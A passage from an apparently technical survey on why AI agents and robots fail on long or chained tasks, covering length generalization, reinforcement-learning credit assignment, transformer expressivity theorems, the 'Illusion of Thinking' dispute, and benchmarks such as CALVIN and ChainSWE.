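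Myers and colleagues call the property in step 2 planning invariance, because an agent that has it gains nothing from a planner that breaks the route into stages. One way to get it is to have the agent learn a distance d between states and always move so as to reduce its distance from the goal. The network that estimates the distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

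which means that going from s to g through a waypoint w is never shorter than going directly.

The argument holds only if the robot has mastered every short trip from every starting point. If it has never practised on the stairs, it may fail on any route that includes them. The ledger agent trained on ten invoices at a time does not meet this condition, because it has never taken a step from a ledger with 190 lines. The counting model nearly met it, since its short sequences covered the whole range of numbers.

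Real agents make errors, so Myers and colleagues also measure η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, a method built around the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, and some more ordinary methods had about 0.5. For an agent that always succeeds at 10 metres, an η of 0.8 implies 51% success at 80 metres, and an η of 0.5 implies 12.5%. (Myers and colleagues call the reach of an agent infinite when η is at least 0.5. They get reach by adding up success rates over all distances, so an agent with infinite reach can still fail at nearly every distant goal.)

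They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Several methods still reached some of the distant goals, but every method succeeded less often than it had on the nearer ones. With a simulated humanoid and in a winding maze, the method built around the triangle inequality again generalized better to distant goals than a standard method did.

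### When longer tasks look different

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, looked for similar effects in language-model agents. Their agents used software tools to process tables. Each step turned one table into another, for instance by sorting its rows. At each step, the agent saw all the tables so far and two possible tool calls, only one of which was right. After training on correct examples of four-step workflows, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters completed all 20 four-step tests. The table shows how many longer workflows it completed, out of 20.

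| Training | What the model saw in the test | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these workflows | All tables | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step workflows | All tables | 5 | 0 |
| 4-step workflows | Only the contents of the table needed next | 20 | 18 |
| Workflows as long as the test | All tables | 20 | 17 |

To find out why the model failed, Nie and colleagues put it in the correct state before each step, so that its earlier mistakes could not affect it, and checked only its next choice. In 16-step workflows, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time after the fourth step. When it saw the contents of only the table it needed, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time.

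So the model could do the later steps but had trouble finding the relevant information among more tables than it had seen in training. The shorter view gave it some unfair help, because the experimenters used the correct answer to choose which table to show. But when they named the relevant table and left the others visible, the model improved but still did worse than with the shorter view, so the extra tables probably also hurt its performance.

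Another experiment kept the number of steps the same in training and testing but changed what the model could see. Models trained on 16-step workflows with only the needed table visible completed all 50 test workflows in that format, but none when every table was visible. This happened in all three training runs. A developer who matches the number of steps but changes how the scaffold displays the work could therefore see a failure that looks like a length problem.

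Nie and colleagues tested transfer from short to long workflows only in their smallest model. A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 workflows that were 16 steps long when all tables were visible, so the weakness may be much smaller in current large models.

### What longer tasks do to training

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the number of actions a task needs while keeping the rules and the required reasoning the same. They found that greater length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. They attribute the instability to how rarely the agent comes across a successful run and how hard it is to tell which actions deserve credit.

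*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to shorten tasks for the agent. In one, the agent could combine several moves into a single action, and in the other it worked towards a series of subgoals. The paper reports steadier training and better results in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than those in training.

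Some of that last gain may come from how one counts length. A Sudoku with 30 empty cells takes 30 actions if the agent fills one cell at a time, but only 10 if it fills three at a time. An agent that combines moves may therefore need no more actions on a long puzzle than one that doesn't needs on a short puzzle.

If the ledger agent earns a reward only when every step of a job is right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, then it earns a reward on a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. Success therefore becomes rare as jobs get longer.

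| Steps in the task | Rewarded runs at 80% step accuracy | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 7.7% | 61% |

At 80% step accuracy, the agent would need about 70,000 attempts at a 50-step task to earn one reward. A common training method, GRPO, makes the problem concrete. It runs the agent several times on the same task and scores run i by how its reward Rᵢ compares with the others:

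(Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If all the runs fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. With eight runs of a 20-step task at 80% accuracy on each step, this happens 91% of the time.

A run that does earn a reward, or just misses one, still carries little information about single steps. If the agent gets 49 invoices right and one wrong, its reward is zero, and training discourages the 49 correct entries along with the mistake. Over many runs this evens out, because the correct entries also appear in successful runs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, estimate how the noise grows with length. In its simplest form, the update to the model's parameters θ after a run of H steps is

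(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the final reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and each of the H terms in the sum is the change that would make one of the actions more likely. If these terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action affects the reward much, the variance of the update grows in proportion to H. A 50-step task would then need about ten times as many runs as a 5-step task for an equally reliable update.

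That is a rough guide, since no single multiplier applies to every task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related. The survey cites a study in which agents that received feedback only at the end of a run settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the sum over steps. Their method tries small random changes to all the model's parameters, keeping each one fixed for a whole run, and then shifts the model towards the changes that scored well. It did about as well as standard reinforcement learning on Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 empty cells, and 12.5 percentage points better on puzzles with 15. The test set had only 32 puzzles, so the gap is four puzzles, which is weak evidence.

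Long runs also cost more, so developers cap their length. *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes in its work on search agents that if a cap ends a run before the agent answers, the agent gets no final feedback, even if the early part of the run was excellent.

### Starting short and building up

A curriculum avoids some of this by starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the agent improves. In the table above, an agent with 80% step accuracy can begin with 5-step tasks, where a third of its runs earn a reward. Once its step accuracy reaches 95%, it can practise on 20-step tasks, because more than a third of those runs will succeed.

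*h1* (2025) builds such a curriculum by linking simple problems into chains and rewarding only the final answer. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of chained problems, training directly on the full length needs exponentially more samples than the curriculum does. The proof assumes that practice on shorter chains does not improve the skill needed at the next step. The curriculum still works because once the agent can reliably do the first nine steps, for example, most runs reach the tenth without an error, so the reward depends mostly on the tenth step. A length curriculum can therefore succeed without any length generalization. When practice at one length also helps with later steps, as it did for counting, training should be faster still.

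*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a curriculum of computer-generated tasks and tested them on tasks longer than any in the curriculum. In a typical task, an agent books a flight and a hotel and reserves a restaurant that fits the arrival time and the hotel's location. Training began with worked examples that used a single service. Reinforcement learning followed, first on tasks that used two services (about 5 tool calls on average), then three or more (about 9), and then services from several areas of business (about 13). No training task needed more than 14 calls.

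Tasks in one test set needed 16 to 18 calls, and tasks in the other needed 24 to 28. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on both sets during the curriculum, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on longer tasks late in training.

These scores are the average share of checks passed, and an agent can pass most of the checks without finishing the job. If it books the flight and the hotel but reserves a table for the wrong evening, it gets much of the credit even though it has failed the task. Yu and colleagues say their results do not establish that agents can reliably complete much longer workflows. Their longest tests were also only twice as long as the longest training tasks, whereas going from 10 invoices to 200 is a twentyfold increase.

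The curriculum gave higher success at every level than training on all the task types mixed together, for a similar amount of computing time. Other training settings also differed, so the order of the tasks may not explain the whole improvement. Starting with short tasks also let the agent complete more practice runs in the same computing time. Because the number of services grew along with the number of calls, the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

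Some tasks are too long even for a curriculum of complete runs. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for tasks that exceed its context window. It first cuts long example runs into pieces the model can imitate, then uses reinforcement learning with increasingly long time limits. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also starts by training the model to imitate long runs, which average 45,000 tokens. Imitation helps when rewards are scarce because an example shows the right action at every step, but someone first has to produce long runs worth copying.

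Training on longer runs can also make an agent worse at short tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a computer's command line from example runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest examples was the most persistent in recovering from errors, which helped on tasks that required it. On one simpler task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while an agent trained on examples half as long succeeded in five of eight and took 13. Eight attempts are too few to show which agent is better at that task, but the failed runs on another simple task suggest how longer examples could hurt. The agent often broke a working program while trying to fix a small formatting flaw.

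## Why do theoretical guarantees about long tasks fail to carry over to trained agents?

In the experiments described so far, skill at short tasks carried over at best to somewhat longer ones, yet some theorems guarantee correct answers at every length. The gap arises because people often conflate three claims. For parity (deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones), the first claim is that some setting of a network's parameters solves the task for strings of any length. The second is that training on short strings will find such a setting. The third is that the trained network will carry out the procedure on a real machine without error. Proving the first claim does not prove the other two.

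### What a transformer can represent

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all positions at once, so a longer input gets more parallel work but no more sequential steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. This class includes parity but probably not tracking the order of five objects through a long list of rearrangements, though that exclusion depends on an unproven conjecture.

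Intermediate steps change this, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer could run a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd". At each step the model looks up the next digit, combines it with the state it last wrote, and writes the new state.

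The model imitates a general computer by writing down, at each step, the new state, the symbol it stores and the direction it moves along a memory tape. It computes its position by adding up its past moves, and it finds the symbol stored there by looking up what it wrote on its last visit.

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
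| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues for networks with finite-precision arithmetic. In these networks, intermediate steps let a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

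In these proofs, the researchers set the parameters by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention and let the precision of the arithmetic grow with the length of the run. They warn that their positive results do not show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well. The negative results also apply to trained networks, because training cannot find a procedure that the network cannot represent.

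### What training can find

Real training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce errors on a sample of data, and nobody can predict in general which parameters it will reach. Theorists therefore study simpler, idealised learners.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a model will generalize to longer inputs when the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data works at every length. Their conjecture is the closest to real training, but it is not a theorem. They assume that training reaches nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths and that the model always writes its most probable next token. Even then, they call generalization likely rather than certain, and they don't expect it to be perfect at every length.

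Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Their learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalises extra layers, high precision, large parameters and attention between distant positions. If one idealised transformer can do the task at every length using only limited information about position, then for all sufficiently large n, the transformer the learner picks is correct on every input up to length n.

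The proof works by elimination. Suppose only 1,000 procedures are simple enough to be candidates. Every incorrect one gives a wrong answer on some input. If each of them fails on at least one input of 300 tokens or fewer, a learner that fits all inputs up to that length has only correct procedures left. The theorem guarantees that such a length exists but gives no way to calculate it.

A real learner meets none of these assumptions exactly. No training set contains all of the about 10¹⁵ possible strings of 50 zeros and ones. Ordinary training also does not minimise this measure of simplicity, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting parameters discourage attention between distant positions in a similar way.

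Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, look at the steps of a task instead of the network. They give three conditions that are together sufficient:

- A single step has only finitely many possible inputs.
- The learner solves the problem by applying the same step over and over.
- The items needed for the next step always lie within a fixed distance of each other in the text.

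Adding whole balances breaks the first condition, because there is no largest balance. Adding one column of digits at a time satisfies it, since two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 give only 200 combinations. But the last digits of two long numbers are far apart in ordinary notation, which breaks the third condition. Writing each column's digits next to each other fixes that.

Xiao and Liu assume that training covers every possible input to a step and that the learner gets all of them right. If training omits even one input, some rule fits all the training data but gives the wrong answer for that input. A learner may avoid that rule, but the data alone cannot guarantee that it will.

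### The cost of requiring generalization

Writing out intermediate steps greatly increases what a transformer can represent, but the known guarantees of length generalization do not extend as far. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, these guarantees cover only problems in TC⁰ even when a transformer writes out its steps. Transformers without intermediate steps were already limited to this class.

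The trouble comes from copying text that contains repetitions and from finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Suppose the ledger agent records whether each invoice is open or paid, and some payments bounce. If the record for invoice 12 reads "open", "paid", "open", "paid", the agent has to find the last entry. Kraus and colleagues propose recording changes instead, such as "open to paid". An invoice that started open is now paid if it has gone from open to paid once more than from paid to open, so the agent can count the changes rather than find the last one. They also give each memory location its own label, called a signpost.

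An idealised learner that uses both signposts and a record of changes, with a supply of labels that grows with the problem, can provably learn to run any computer program at any length. In experiments, small transformers were trained in the ordinary way on sequences of up to 30 tokens. On parity, recording changes worked at twice the training length, where the usual format failed. When tracking five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further.

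Kraus and colleagues report the three best runs for each format, chosen with a validation set that included longer sequences. A developer who had only short examples for choosing among runs might get worse results.

### How long the training examples must be

A guarantee is of little use to a developer who doesn't know how long the training examples have to be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first numerical bounds on that length for transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. For any long input, they construct a short one on which the learned network and the correct network both behave almost as they do on the long input. So if the two networks agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on the long ones.

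For a network with one layer and finite precision, the length that suffices is at most proportional to the larger of two terms. One grows with the size of the vocabulary and the accuracy required. The other is

2^(p/γ),

where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. With p = 16 and γ = 1, this is 65,536 tokens. With γ = 0.5, it is over four billion. The term appears because rounding in their model removes everything but the highest-scoring positions from the network's attention once a text is that long. Shorter texts do not show how the network will then behave.

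*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the arithmetic inside attention is not rounded, no computable formula gives a training length sufficient for all transformers of a given size to generalize to longer inputs. This holds even for transformers with two layers.

For any equation with whole-number unknowns, Yang and colleagues construct a network that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none if it doesn't. The number of times a letter appears in the string represents the value of an unknown. If a formula for the training length existed, anyone could test an equation by running its network on every string up to that length. If the network rejected them all, it would match a network that rejects everything, so the formula would guarantee that it rejects longer strings too, and the equation would have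 no solution. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can decide this for every equation, so no such formula can exist.

If the network also rounds inside attention, there is a bound on how long the training examples must be, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the worst case, the learner needs examples that long. A one-layer network with 16 bits of precision can represent the rule "answer yes if the text contains at least 65,536 a's". On every shorter text, it gives the same answers as a network that always answers "no".

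These results describe the worst case over all possible tasks, so a particular task may need only short examples, as counting did. But they rule out a general method for determining when the examples are long enough.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number and the length of examples together. In the fixed-precision networks they study, each new internal state is a one-way change, and C is an upper limit on how many such changes can happen before any difference between the learned and correct networks must show. If the learner trains on N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s, its error rate on longer strings is at most

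(s / (s − 1)) × B / (N × a).

Here B depends on the sizes of the networks, and a is the chance of getting at least C successes in K tries when each try succeeds with probability 1/s. This chance is a lower limit on the share of training strings long enough to be fully informative. The table shows what this implies for two symbols and C = 20.

| Longest training string (K) | Informative share (a) | Examples needed, relative to K = 80 |
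|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 20 | 0.000001 | About 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 80 | Nearly 1 | 1 |

A developer who doubles the length from 20 to 40 therefore needs roughly 600,000 times fewer examples, but doubling it again to 80 cuts the number needed by less than half. Henry and colleagues found a similar trade-off in small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way and tested on strings five times as long. However, they kept only the runs that got every training example right.

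Henry and colleagues' theory covers two idealised learners. One returns any network that fits the data, and the other tries random parameters until a network fits. They acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models. The theory therefore supports using part of a training budget for longer examples, but the developer of the ledger agent cannot use it to choose between 50 invoices and 500.

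### What goes wrong on a real machine

Even a network that has learned the right procedure has to run it with rounded numbers. Suppose it tracks its position in a text by computing 1/n at the nth token. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same value, so the network cannot distinguish these positions. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this problem by letting the precision grow with the length of the run, but precision stays constant on a real machine with a fixed number format.

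Sampling adds errors of its own. The theorems usually assume that the model always writes its most probable token, but many systems pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The chance of at least one wrong pick then grows with the length of the trace, as in LeCun's argument. Always taking the most probable token would remove these errors, but not any that the model has learned.

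Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory by the same rule at every step. This design doesn't limit the length of the text, but many such networks get worse beyond their training length. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) attributes this to unexplored states. After 100,000 tokens, the memory can hold combinations of values that never arose in training on 2,000 tokens, so the update rule was never trained to handle them. This is the same problem as with the car that drifted towards the kerb, except that the unfamiliar situation is inside the network.

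One remedy is to start some training texts with the model's memory already filled, either with random noise or with what another text left there. After 500 extra training steps of this kind, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. Since such brief training was enough, the models' earlier failure on long texts was evidently not due to a lack of capacity.

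### A guarantee for agents that use tools

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem much closer to an agent's situation. It concerns state-space models (a modern family of recurrent networks) and any other model with a fixed-size memory.

They first prove a limit. Such a model's answer depends only on the state of its memory when it starts to answer. A memory of 20 bits has about a million possible states, but two seven-digit numbers have about 18 million possible sums, so the model must get most of them wrong. Reasoning for longer before it answers does not help, and neither does a single call to a tool. (Real models have far larger memories. A million bits would be enough to hold a sum of 300,000 digits, so this limit does not explain why a model fails at 20.)

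The limit disappears if the model can use an outside memory any number of times. In the proof, the memory is a row of cells with a pointer, and the model can read the current cell, write to it, or move the pointer left or right. For any task that a computer program can solve, Malach and colleagues construct training traces that record each step of the program: its current state, the symbol it reads, the symbol it writes, its next move, and its next state. The learner stores these steps in a table. When it encounters a recorded pair of state and symbol again, it looks up the pair and does what the program did.

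For example, a program that computes parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and reads a 0, a 1 or the end of the string, which gives six pairs of state and input. The string 011 covers four of them, because the program reads a 0, a 1 and the end in the even state, and a 1 in the odd state. The string 10 covers the other two. After these two examples, the learner can handle a string of a million digits, because no new pair can come up.

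Larger programs have pairs that rarely occur, and the proof allows for the learner missing some of them. It shows that with enough traces of sufficient length, the missed pairs are so rare that they cause failures in only a small share of tasks at any length.

This works only if someone already knows a procedure for the task and writes out every step of it in the training traces. The traces must contain everything the next action depends on, and the same pair must always lead to the same action. They must also include nearly all the pairs that will matter later. The learner in the proof copies its table exactly, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Malach and colleagues believe that a similar result holds for more natural learners but have not proved it.

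They also tested ordinary training, using traces generated by programs. The table shows the greatest length at which each model scored above 5%, and its accuracy at that length.

| Model | Numbers of up to 10 digits times one digit | Tower of Hanoi with up to 8 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (state-space model) | 1,000 digits, 100% | 12 disks, 49% |
| LSTM (older recurrent network) | 500 digits, 100% | 8 disks, 100% |
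| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits, 79% | 8 disks, 100% |
| Mistral (transformer with limited attention span) | 13 digits, 25% | 8 disks, 100% |

Mamba also went from adding 5-digit numbers to adding 1,000-digit numbers without an error, which is some of the strongest length generalization in the literature. The Hanoi result is weaker, and it comes from the best of ten training runs. The theorem also covers the Mistral model, which has a fixed-size memory as Malach and colleagues define it, but the model barely got past its training length. Having the kind of memory the theorem requires is evidently not enough for an ordinary network to learn to handle much longer tasks.

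In a more realistic test, models had to repair a bug that spanned several files of a program. Malach and colleagues trained Mamba and Pythia models of similar size on projects of up to 16 files, using about 100,000 traces from each of three coding agents. Pythia did better on small projects when it learned from a language-model agent. On projects larger than those in training, Mamba stayed much more accurate, but only if it learned from agents that alternated between running and editing the code.

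An open environment could break the guarantee. A colleague might edit the ledger after the agent reads a cell but before it writes to it. A supplier might send a kind of document that appeared in none of the traces. The learner in the proof stops when it meets an unfamiliar pair, but a trained network may guess and continue. The proof also assumes that the tool never fails and includes no way to recover, so if a single "move right" command fails silently, the agent will be one cell off from then on.

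### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

People also make the opposite mistake and infer from a failure on long tasks that a system could never do them. A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to justify that inference. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one
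- Checker Jumping, where two colours of checkers in a row have to swap sides
- River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together
- Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A simulator checked each move. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The paper suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers.

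Part of the collapse may come from measuring the puzzle's size by its number of disks. Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy per move is constant. This effect does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning.

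Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper written with the language model Claude Opus, partly as a joke. It made two serious objections. The first was that the models could not fit the longer answers into their output limits. A 15-disk solution takes over 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one. The second objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the test had penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles.

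The second objection is right about those puzzles, but neither objection explains all the results. The models were already failing at Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 31. A correct program shows that a model knows the procedure, or remembers it from the many textbooks that include it, but not that it can carry out a thousand moves itself.

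Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time so that output length would not limit them, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. In River Crossing, models easily solved solvable puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The boats must have held more than three people. With four seats, a simple pattern of crossings works for any number of pairs, so a long solution is not necessarily hard to find.

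The original experiments are therefore decent evidence that these particular models executed long procedures unreliably, but poor evidence of a limit in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof showed that a transformer with enough intermediate steps can represent such procedures, and later systems executed much longer ones. GPT-5 carried out over 2,000 additions in one turn in the running-sum task, and Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle by having models vote on each move.

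### What to check before relying on a guarantee

Anyone who wants to apply a theorem about long tasks to a real agent can test the assumptions that most often fail:

- Independent errors. Run the same task several times. If the agent keeps failing at the same steps, its errors are not independent, and a calculation that multiplies step accuracies will mislead.
- A fixed error rate. Give the agent the same kind of step early and late in a run, with a correct record each time. Any difference means that accuracy on short runs cannot simply be projected forward.
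- Exact learning. No finite test can confirm this. An agent that makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent steps may still have an error rate of one in 1,000 (at that rate, a clean run of 3,000 happens 5% of the time), and would then fail most 1,000-step tasks.
- Known task structure. Write down everything the correct next step depends on, and check that the agent can see it. Then look through records of real use for combinations that never came up in training.
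- A stationary environment. Find out who else can change the files, whether tools ever fail without an error message, and how often websites, software or rules change during a run.

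## What goes wrong when an agent does many tasks in a row without a reset?

An agent changes its environment as it works. Suppose a household robot does ten chores, a tester tidies the room after each one, and the robot succeeds every time. If nobody tidies up, only the first chore starts from a tidy room. The second starts from whatever the first left behind, perhaps a half-open drawer, a cup near the edge of the table and the arm in an odd position. A software agent leaves changed files, and it may also carry its conversation history or notes into the next task.

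If an agent completes each task with probability p, and nothing carries over between tasks, it completes a chain of n tasks with probability pⁿ, so longer chains fail more often. To find out whether carry-over causes additional failures, researchers can compare the share of chains the agent actually completes with pⁿ.

### Five instructions in a row

The benchmark *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. The robot gets a chain of five instructions, one at a time. It might have to open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block out again, stack it on another block and close the drawer. Nobody resets the desk between instructions, and the first failure ends the chain. The full test has 1,000 chains.

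If each instruction had an independent 90% chance of success, 59% of five-instruction chains would finish (0.9⁵). The table below applies the same calculation to each system's success rate on the first instruction. The figures for OpenVLA come from *Think Proprioceptively* (2026), and those for UniVLA come from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which also reports results for its own robot model. The last row is a model trained and tested in *RoboSeed* (2026).

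| System | First instruction | All five, if independent | All five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN baseline (2021) | 48.9% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| OpenVLA | 91.3% | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| UniVLA (2025) | 98.9% | 94.6% | 75.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (2026) | 100% | 100% | 88.1% |
| RoboSeed's model (2026) | 88.9% | 55.5% | 57.1% |

Progress has been large, even larger than the table suggests, because the 2021 baseline was trained and tested at the same desk, while OpenVLA, UniVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 were tested at a desk with a new layout and new textures. But every system except RoboSeed's completed fewer chains than its success rate on the first instruction would predict.

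Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never failed the first instruction. It failed the second in 17 chains, the third in 23, the fourth in 34 and the fifth in 45, so its failure rate among the chains still running rose from zero to 4.9%. A mix of easy and hard chains alone would have made the rate fall, as happened in the ledger runs, which mixed typed invoices and blurry scans.

This still doesn't prove that the state of the desk caused the later failures, because later instructions differ from the first ones and may be harder. For example, an instruction to put down a block the robot is holding can't come first, because the gripper starts out empty. If the later instructions are easier for a particular model, they could hide the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, so RoboSeed's close match with the prediction doesn't prove independence either. A fair test would give the robot the same fifth instruction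 twice, once with the desk as its own first four tasks left it and once with the desk freshly arranged.

In the original CALVIN experiments, the baseline succeeded at 53.9% of single tasks when each began from the opening moment of a recorded demonstration, but at only 48.9% of first instructions in a chain, which began with the arm in a neutral position. Mees and colleagues noticed that success depended heavily on where the arm started, and suspected that the model was inferring the task from its surroundings. An arm near the drawer handle suggests that the task is to open the drawer, but after a different task, the arm's position can be misleading. This is a distribution shift like the drifting car's, but it can happen even after a perfectly executed task.

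### When one skill ends where the next cannot start

Roboticists often train a separate policy, or skill, for each part of a long task and run the skills one after another. Each skill works only from some starting states, so the sequence fails when one skill succeeds but ends in a state the next can't start from. For example, the CALVIN benchmark counts a drawer as opened once it has moved 10 centimetres. A robot that stops there has succeeded, but if the next skill learned to push blocks into a fully open drawer, the block may not fit.

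One solution is to train each skill to start from more states, but the skill may then also end in more varied states, so the next skill has to handle even more starting states. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) instead restricts where each skill ends. In its furniture-assembly tasks, a second network learns to recognise states from which the next skill can start, and training gives the first skill extra reward for ending in such a state.

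One skill may end in a state that suits the next skill but makes later ones harder. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) reports that even when skills match at first, their end states drift away from what the following skill can handle. Its method estimates V(s), the probability of completing the whole task from state s, and directs each skill to end where V is high. For example, a grip on a needle that works for the next movement but makes the one after it awkward would get a low value.

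*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains each skill on the states that the previous one actually produces:

1. Train the first skill from ordinary starting states.
2. Run it many times, and save a complete copy of the simulator's state whenever it succeeds.
3. Train the second skill from a random selection of those saved states.
4. Repeat for each later skill.

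The paper then compares each skill's success within the chain with its success alone, a comparison missing from CALVIN's published scores. The method suits tasks with a fixed order, because ten skills that can follow one another in any order have 90 possible handovers, and retraining one skill changes the states it leaves for the others. The method also relies on saving complete states, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real kitchen.

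Xiaomi's researchers also had a real two-armed robot fold towels continuously for half an hour, twice with each method. The robot took towels from a tray, flattened them, folded them twice and put them aside. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports 1.2 folded towels per minute for its own method, or about 36 per run, and about one per minute for three others. With one of those three, the robot often picked up several layers of a towel at once, so flinging the towel did not flatten it. The robot then kept repeating the fling instead of taking a new grip.

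Towels per minute is a poor measure of reliability. A robot that takes 50 seconds per towel and never fails folds 1.2 towels per minute, but so does one that takes 40 seconds and fails every thirteenth attempt by reaching the experimenters' two-minute limit. A half-hour test is also short compared with the hours or days between human interventions that Sharma and colleagues considered reasonable for a working robot. Each towel comes fresh from the tray, so earlier attempts affect later ones less than they would in a kitchen where every chore rearranges the room.

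### Successive changes to one code base

The same software task can easily be run from two different starting points, because files are easy to copy. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. A fix counted only if it passed hidden tests, which also checked that it had not broken anything else.

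Each model fixed the same bugs under three conditions. In the first, the project contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs in the chain. In the second, it contained the model's earlier fixes, but the model started a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it also contained the model's earlier fixes, but the model continued the same conversation from one bug to the next. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, averaged over three ways of managing its context.

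| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own earlier fixes, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Its own earlier fixes, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

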